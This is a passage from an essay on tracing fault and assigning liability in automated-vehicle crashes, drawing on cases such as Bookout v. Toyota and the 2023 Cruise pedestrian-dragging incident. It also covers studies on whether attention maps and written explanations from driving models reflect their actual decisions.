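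The argument depends on two meanings of "control". To an engineer, someone controls a machine if they can choose inputs that produce the outputs they want. Soh argues that in negligence law, control means being in a position to determine the risk that something poses to others. He cites, for example, *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), in which the UK Supreme Court held a council liable for abuse by foster parents. The council approved, inspected and supervised the foster parents and could remove the child, although it did not run their household.

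On this definition, several parties control an automated vehicle. The manufacturer controls the risks from its hardware. The developer decides how to train and test the software and whether to release it. A fleet company chooses which vehicles to run and whether to put safety drivers in them. An owner may have some control too, for instance by selecting an aggressive driving mode.

In Soh's account, responsibility depends on which of these parties had the most control over the particular risk that caused the harm, so their order varies from case to case. If a new vehicle's brakes fail, the manufacturer is primarily responsible. If the brakes work but the software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the developer is. A fleet company that installed the software without checking that it suited its vehicles may have to pay part of the damages.

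This is a good answer to part of Yavar Bathaee's worry about opaque software. A developer may not be able to predict a particular swerve, but can easily foresee that careless training or testing will injure somebody. Soh concedes that it may still be hard to prove that more careful work would have prevented the crash.

Soh's account identifies possible defendants but gives less help in choosing between them. Almost everyone connected with a vehicle has some influence over its risks, and Soh writes that "in some sense, everyone is a driver". He leaves the final allocation of liability partly to policy. In Austin the choice would be simple, since Waymo developed the software, ran the fleet and owned the Jaguar. It would be harder if a contractor had employed the agent. Soh cites a 1946 case in which a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver and stayed liable for his negligence because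 it had not handed over control of how he worked. By that reasoning, a court would ask whether Waymo or the contractor controlled how the agent answered questions.

### Modified vehicles and missed updates

More parties can affect a vehicle's behaviour when it is privately owned. The manufacturer writes the updates, but the owner may be able to postpone them or pay somebody to alter the software.

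Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Suppose an owner ignores a safety-critical update for two months, and the car then hits a cyclist because of a fault the update would have fixed. The insurer must still pay the cyclist. It can recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows, if he knew or ought to have known that the update was safety-critical. If the owner is also hurt, the policy may exclude or limit his own claim. Similar rules apply if he alters the software in a way the policy prohibits.

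An owner is liable for missing an update only if the omission led directly to the accident, so neglecting to update the maps does not make him liable for a brake failure. Whether he should have known an update was critical depends largely on what the manufacturer told him. The manufacturer may also have been able to disable the automated feature until he installed the update. If it could have done so cheaply and chose not to, it is hard to put all the blame on the owner.

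In England and Wales, it is also a crime to intentionally interfere with a motor vehicle, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Prosecutors must prove intent to interfere, but not intent to hurt anyone. A user-in-charge who tampers with the vehicle may also lose the protection given by the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

### Telling intrusion from malfunction

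An outsider who gains access without permission may become the main culprit, though a company that neglected its security could share the liability. The British insurance scheme may not cover every intrusion, because under the 2018 Act a car is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it. If an intruder alters the software and leaves, the car is still driving itself and the insurer must pay, but if the intruder steers it remotely, the insurer could argue that the Act does not apply.

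Investigators can look for several differences between an intrusion and a malfunction.

| Comparison | Points to malfunction | Points to intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software against the official release | They match | They differ, and the owner and manufacturer can explain why they did not change it |
| Commands in the vehicle's log against the company's records | Every remote command has a matching session | A command has no matching session, or its supposed sender was not at work |
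| The same software in the same conditions | The fault recurs | The fault does not recur |

None of these is conclusive alone. Some malfunctions are too rare to reproduce, and an intruder using an employee's login would leave records that appear normal. The companies' letters to Markey describe some records that could help. Aurora ties each session to an individual user, and Tesla requires a hardware device as part of the login. May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log and records their screens, which could show whether an employee was at the desk. But once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent.

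An intruder might also erase logs, so it would help to keep a copy that neither the vehicle nor the company's ordinary staff can alter. A company being sued has a reason to blame an unknown outsider, so a court should expect evidence of an intrusion and not infer one merely because the engineers cannot find a fault.

Even after identifying the intruder, prosecutors would still have to prove his state of mind. Britain's most serious computer-misuse offence requires intent to cause serious damage or recklessness about causing it. Someone who takes over a car to crash it plainly meets that requirement, but someone who hacks in to copy its location history and accidentally disables a sensor may not, unless he realised that he was putting people at risk.

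## Whether a failure can be traced to its source

If investigators use the logs to rule out an intruder and find no mistake by a remote worker, they have to find out which part of the vehicle failed and why. This generally gets harder as engineers write less of the driving software by hand, but the difficulty also depends on what the vehicle recorded and who can see those records.

### Several causes of one crash

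Suppose a driverless van hits a cyclist at dusk. Engineers find that the fleet company had not cleaned a camera, that the developer's latest update had raised the software's confidence threshold for braking, and that the cyclist had no rear light. They rerun the encounter in a simulator, changing one fact at a time.

| Camera | Software | Cyclist's rear light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Updated | None | Van hits her |
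| Clean | Updated | None | Van stops |
| Dirty | Previous version | None | Van stops |
| Dirty | Updated | On | Van stops |

The dirty camera, the update and the missing light were each necessary for the collision to happen, so under the "but for" test the fleet company, the developer and the cyclist all caused it. The test does not rank them, so a civil court would still have to divide the fault among them.

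The same test can also fail to identify anyone responsible. If the van's camera and radar had both failed, and either failure alone was enough to cause the crash, repairing only one of them would not have prevented it. Each supplier could then say that its part made no difference. Minnesota's Supreme Court faced this problem in 1920, after two fires merged and burned a man's property. It held that a railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage. Many American courts now ask whether a cause was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

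Engineers who tested the van's parts separately might find no fault, because the failure required both the software update and a dirty camera. If the developer replaced the update a week later, engineers testing the current version would also find none.

Some driving software can also behave differently under identical conditions, because it chooses partly at random or because its processors finish their work in a different order. Suppose the van crashes in 30 of 1,000 reruns with the update and in 10 of 1,000 without it. If the update never prevents a crash, it accounts for about 20 of the 30, so there is a 67% chance that it caused the actual crash. That is enough for a civil claim but leaves far too much doubt for a criminal conviction.

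### NASA's search for a fault in Toyota's software

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, so an expert should be able to read them and find the mistake. Toyota's electronic throttle ran on software of this kind. From the 2002 model year, the Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer opened the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power.

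After drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. According to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), NASA engineers used several automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code. They also examined six cars whose owners had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. The interference made some engines slow down or stall, but it never made a car speed up.

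The engineers found that a tin whisker, a thin metal crystal that can grow on tin surfaces, had partly short-circuited the two sensors in one complainant's accelerator pedal. A large acceleration would have required a second, very specific fault, and the warranty records did not show the pattern of error codes that such faults should have left. The engineers also found no path in the code that would open the throttle without the driver.

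NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large accelerations, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The US transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went much further, saying that there was no electronic cause of high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA can't find unintended acceleration causes in Toyota's electronic throttle control system*.

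NASA was cautious largely because the events were so rare. Owners reported about one per 100,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, six cars in normal use would need about 50,000 years to have a 95% chance of producing one. The engineers could not find a Toyota that naturally repeated a large acceleration, and the 2005 Camry's event data recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

### Bookout v. Toyota

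The trial that tested the software theory concerned the crash of a 2005 Camry. Jean Bookout was driving the car in Eufaula, Oklahoma, in September 2007 when it sped out of control. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had spent about 18 months with a small team studying Toyota's code in a secure room. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several points on which NASA had lacked information or received wrong information.

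| Point | NASA's understanding | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware protection against memory errors | Present | Absent |
| Share of the stack in use at worst (the stack is memory for temporary data) | 41% | 94% |
| Backup copies of critical values | Always kept | Missing for some, including the throttle command |
| Program on the separate monitoring chip | Not supplied to NASA | Reviewed |

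The stack figure matters because a program that overfills its stack can overwrite other data. According to Barr, the Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, or tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. One, which he called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran most of the safety checks. A single altered bit of memory could stop it. The throttle could then stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator, and the checks that should have caught the problem would have stopped too.

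Another expert's vehicle tests supported this account. When testers deliberately stopped the task in a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no safety feature intervened for about 30 seconds. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the safety feature did not act until she fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

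These tests showed what would happen if Task X stopped, but not that it had stopped in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. He said that restarting the car erased the evidence and Toyota should have programmed the car to log such errors. With 24 tasks, there were more than 16 million combinations of failures to test, each of which could begin in thousands of states.

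The plaintiffs therefore relied on ruling out other causes. Their experts found no mechanical fault and no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal. Beasley Allen, a law firm that sues carmakers over such crashes, says that a locked rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark after Bookout pulled the parking brake, and that Toyota's own tests showed a properly working car would have stopped in time. Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The skid mark is strong evidence that she wanted to stop but weaker evidence of which pedal she was pressing, since a driver who has confused the pedals may also pull the parking brake.

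In October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation (Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013)). The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* also records the jurors' findings on Toyota's state of mind. On Bookout's claims, they found clear and convincing evidence that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, but not that it had acted intentionally and with malice. They rejected her claim of deceit. The parties settled for a confidential sum before the jury considered punitive damages.

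The jury could reach its verdict without a reproduced fault because it only had to find that a defect more likely than not caused the crash. Federal judge James Selna took a similar approach that month in the case of Ida St. John, whose 2005 Camry had sped through a school yard. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (Selna, 2013), he acknowledged that no single expert had shown that an identified defect caused the collision, but he let the design-defect claim go to trial because the law did not require her side to identify a specific defect. This reasoning resembles the malfunction doctrine.

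This approach is fair to drivers who cannot see a manufacturer's code, but it depends heavily on ruling out a pedal mistake, which a driver may sincerely deny making. Barr's evidence is more convincing in showing that Toyota's design left the driver poorly protected if the software failed. He said Toyota could, at no extra cost per car, have programmed the monitoring chip to reset the computer whenever the driver braked and the throttle stayed open. An engineer can judge that criticism without knowing what happened in Eufaula.

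### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

An automated driving system is far more complicated than an electronic throttle, but it can be easier to investigate if it records its intermediate outputs. Many such systems have separate parts for detecting objects, working out the vehicle's position, and planning its movements. Investigators can compare each part's output with what was really there, as they did after the Tempe crash with the Uber system's changing labels for the pedestrian.

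On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to trace the technical causes. The sequence was as follows:

1. The robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before anything hit her (IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*).
2. A human-driven car in the next lane, about a car's length ahead, struck her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.
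3. The robotaxi's sensors registered that collision. It slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph (Smart Cities Dive).
4. It braked to a stop but misread the collision as a blow to its side.
5. It then tried to pull over to the edge of the road, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the chain of causes Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Together, these errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

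The woman's two sets of injuries had different causes. Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, so the human driver is the obvious person to blame for throwing her into its path. The dragging would not have happened without that driver either, but it also required Cruise's software to misread the impact and the car's design to let it move afterward. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay still after any collision until a person had checked the scene, the perception errors would not have injured her further.

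The design choice to have the car pull over after a collision is more useful to a court than the perception errors, because somebody at Cruise presumably made it deliberately. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, since a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous if a person may be under the car. According to Fox Business, the analysis also concluded that a human driver would have done better. Most drivers who had just hit a pedestrian would get out and look for her before moving the car.

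Outsiders can check only part of this account. Koopman (2024) had to rely mainly on two reports that Cruise had commissioned to study the crash. Exponent wrote an 86-page technical analysis, which Cruise published with redactions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a 109-page report, mostly about who at Cruise knew what and whom they told.

### What Cruise told regulators

The morning after the crash, Cruise staff met with several agencies. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud, relying on a video to show it. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise tried to share the full 45-second recording, but that "internet connectivity issues" let only part of it through.

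California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at that meeting (Cruise). Smith (2024) points out that Cruise described the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, due 30 days after the crash. Smith also notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own.

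Quinn Emanuel criticised "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment" (Fortune (2024)) but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

California's utilities commission also approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise in June 2024. Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle the case, which could have cost it $1.5 million. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million civil penalty that September for incomplete crash reports. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). General Motors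 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for how its car drove. Prosecutors could show what employees knew on the morning of 3 October and compare it with what they wrote that day. It would have been much harder to prove that anyone at Cruise had foreseen that the software would misclassify a collision and the car would drag somebody.

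### Replay and counterfactual simulation

A modular system like Cruise's records a conclusion that an investigator can check, such as "side collision". A large learned driving model may turn camera images into a planned path without generating any such conclusion, and reading its code would reveal little about why it produced that path.

Investigators can instead run the model again and observe what it does:

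1. They load the software that was driving, give it the recorded sensor data, and check that it makes the same decision. If it does not, something is missing from the record or differs in the setup.
2. They change one fact, such as the position of a pedestrian, and leave everything else alone.
3. They let the simulation continue, so that the vehicle's new decision has consequences.
4. They repeat the test many times, with small variations in the scene and different random choices by the software.

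The third step is the hardest to do accurately. A recording shows the road only from where the vehicle went. If the vehicle brakes sooner in the simulation, the simulator has to generate images from positions the camera never occupied and assume how other people would have reacted. A lawyer could reasonably ask whether the model responded to the changed fact or to something unrealistic in the generated images.

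*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) shows how such testing can work without access to a system's internals. Zhou used records of 143 real crashes in China to build a simulated scene in which a car controlled by Baidu's Apollo driving system follows another vehicle. Varying the two speeds, the distance between the vehicles and the front vehicle's braking produced 60,480 versions. Zhou judged Apollo only by what happened in the simulation. A search program found 96.83% of the versions that ended in a crash.

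An investigator could use a similar search to find out how close a real crash was to the limit of the system's abilities. If Apollo avoided a collision in every slightly easier version of the event, the real crash was near that limit. If it also crashed in many easy versions, a more general fault is likely. However, the front vehicle in Zhou's study followed a preset course and did not react to the car behind it.

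### Attention maps

Simulation takes time and skill, so lawyers may prefer an explanation drawn from the model itself. They might turn to its attention weights, which are numbers in many modern networks that control how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Developers often display these weights as a map that highlights cars or people. In court, a highlighted cyclist could look like proof that the vehicle had detected her and kept going anyway.

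*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tests whether the highlighted objects influence the driving. The study used PlanT 2.0, a planning network with 41.4 million parameters that receives a list of nearby objects and plans a speed and a path. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, the researchers removed the objects one at a time and counted an object as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

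They then compared the relevant objects with those that stood out in the attention weights, using three ways of combining the weights. The table shows results for a method that sums the weights across the whole network. Each column uses the threshold that produced the method's best overall result on that measure, so no single threshold produces all of these figures.

| Scene | Relevant objects found when there was one | Relevant objects found when there were two | Single highlighted objects that were relevant |
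|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects were relevant, the network's attention typically highlighted one of them. When it highlighted a single object, that object was irrelevant about half the time at junctions and about three quarters of the time on straight roads. The network tended to give most weight to the vehicle directly ahead. In one junction scene, it highlighted a car that was leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing its path, an error that would mislead an inquiry.

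The removal test is a "but for" test, so it can miss objects that matter. If two pedestrians are crossing and either alone would make the car brake, removing one changes nothing, so the test would class both as irrelevant. An investigator should therefore remove objects in combination as well as one at a time. The study also covers only one planner in simulated traffic, and attention in a different network might be more informative.

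### Written reasons

Some newer driving models also produce a written explanation, such as "slowing for the pedestrian". A jury would understand this much more easily than a map of weights and might treat it as testimony. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that write such explanations understand what causes a vehicle to act.

Their benchmark uses 850 real street scenes from Boston and Singapore. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle nearby. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences, with help from a language model and human reviewers. They also prepared 1,000 paths the car might reasonably have taken if the scene had been different.

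The test covered ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 45.8%, and four models did worse than that. A model's score was almost unrelated to its error in predicting the car's real path (the correlation was −0.1). UniDrive-VLA predicted the path best, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

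A correlation across 13 models is weak evidence, since a sample that small is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. It also does not show whether a particular model's explanation matched its own decision. Chembu and colleagues tested that more directly by replacing a model's written reasoning with reasons for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path did not change at all, and OpenREAD's did not change whenever it had visual input. In those cases, the written reasoning did not control the driving. The researchers tested only one scene, so the result shows that the mismatch can happen, but not that it is common.

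Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether models' driving decisions depend on the object that causes an accident. They showed models video from just before real accidents and asked them to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed. They then hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. One model that the researchers had trained to reason about "what if" questions changed its decision about equally often in all three cases (52.4% of the time for the cause, 54.6% for an irrelevant object and 51.9% for background).

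These were small open models that the researchers trained for the experiment, and a commercial system might do better. But its manufacturer should have to demonstrate that, because a model that had only learned how people describe driving would also produce fluent explanations.

### Tests of behaviour as evidence

The three studies support a strong objection to using attention maps or written reasons as evidence of why a vehicle acted. Either could make a company look guilty or innocent for reasons unrelated to the crash. A statement like "I saw the cyclist" would be especially damaging, because jurors might hear it as a confession of recklessness even though the vehicle has no state of mind.

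A court can trace a failure without relying on the model's own explanation. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found which objects mattered by removing them and measuring what changed, without having to interpret the network's internal numbers. An investigator could study a crash the same way. If a vehicle fails to brake for a cyclist in 300 of 1,000 simulated approaches at dusk and in 5 of 1,000 at noon, poor light is very likely part of the cause, whatever the model writes about it. Such tests resemble soid's queries but give estimates rather than proofs.

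On balance, the reply is right about what the vehicle did and would have done. Attention maps and written reasons can still suggest what to test, but a court should give them little weight until a controlled test confirms them.

Behavioural tests are less useful for tracing a failure back to people. The dusk result would not show whether the developer had too few recordings of cyclists in poor light, labelled them badly or rewarded speed too generously. To test one of these explanations directly, engineers would have to correct the suspected mistake, train the model again and see whether the failure disappeared. Training involves chance, so they might need to repeat this several times, which could be very expensive for a large model. If the cost is too high, investigators will have to rely on the company's training records and test reports.

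How far back a failure must be traced depends on the claim. Marchant and Bazzi expect courts to presume that an automated vehicle is defective if it broke a traffic rule and caused the crash, subject to defences such as a valid excuse. An injured cyclist might then need only a video of the crash. A prosecutor alleging that managers knew about the danger would have to trace the failure to them.

### What has to be preserved

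These tests work only if someone has kept a record of the software the vehicle was running and the inputs it received, and an ordinary crash log is not enough.

| What to keep | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact software version, including the model's learned numbers | Engineers may test a program that was not driving |
| The sensor inputs, with their order and timing | The software may make a different decision from the one it made on the road |
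| The settings, such as maps, sensor calibration, speed limits and remote instructions | A fault in a setting may look like a fault in the model, or disappear |
| The random seeds | Engineers can estimate how often the vehicle crashes but may be unable to repeat this crash |

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its apparently random choices. With the same seed, software, inputs and timing, the computer should make the same choices again. In the van example, engineers could use the seed to rerun the actual crash without the update, which would be better evidence than a 67% probability calculated from other runs.

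Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that listing the same objects in a different order could change PlanT's planned speed. In about 1% of cases, the change was more than 2 metres per second (4.5 mph). Over a few seconds, that difference could turn a near miss into a collision.

Companies replace driving software often, so they should have to keep every version that has run on public roads, along with the tools needed to run it. This is a modest burden because thousands of vehicles use the same release. Sensor recordings take up far more space, and companies may reasonably delete most of them, but they should automatically save the recordings of a crash before anyone restarts or updates the vehicle.
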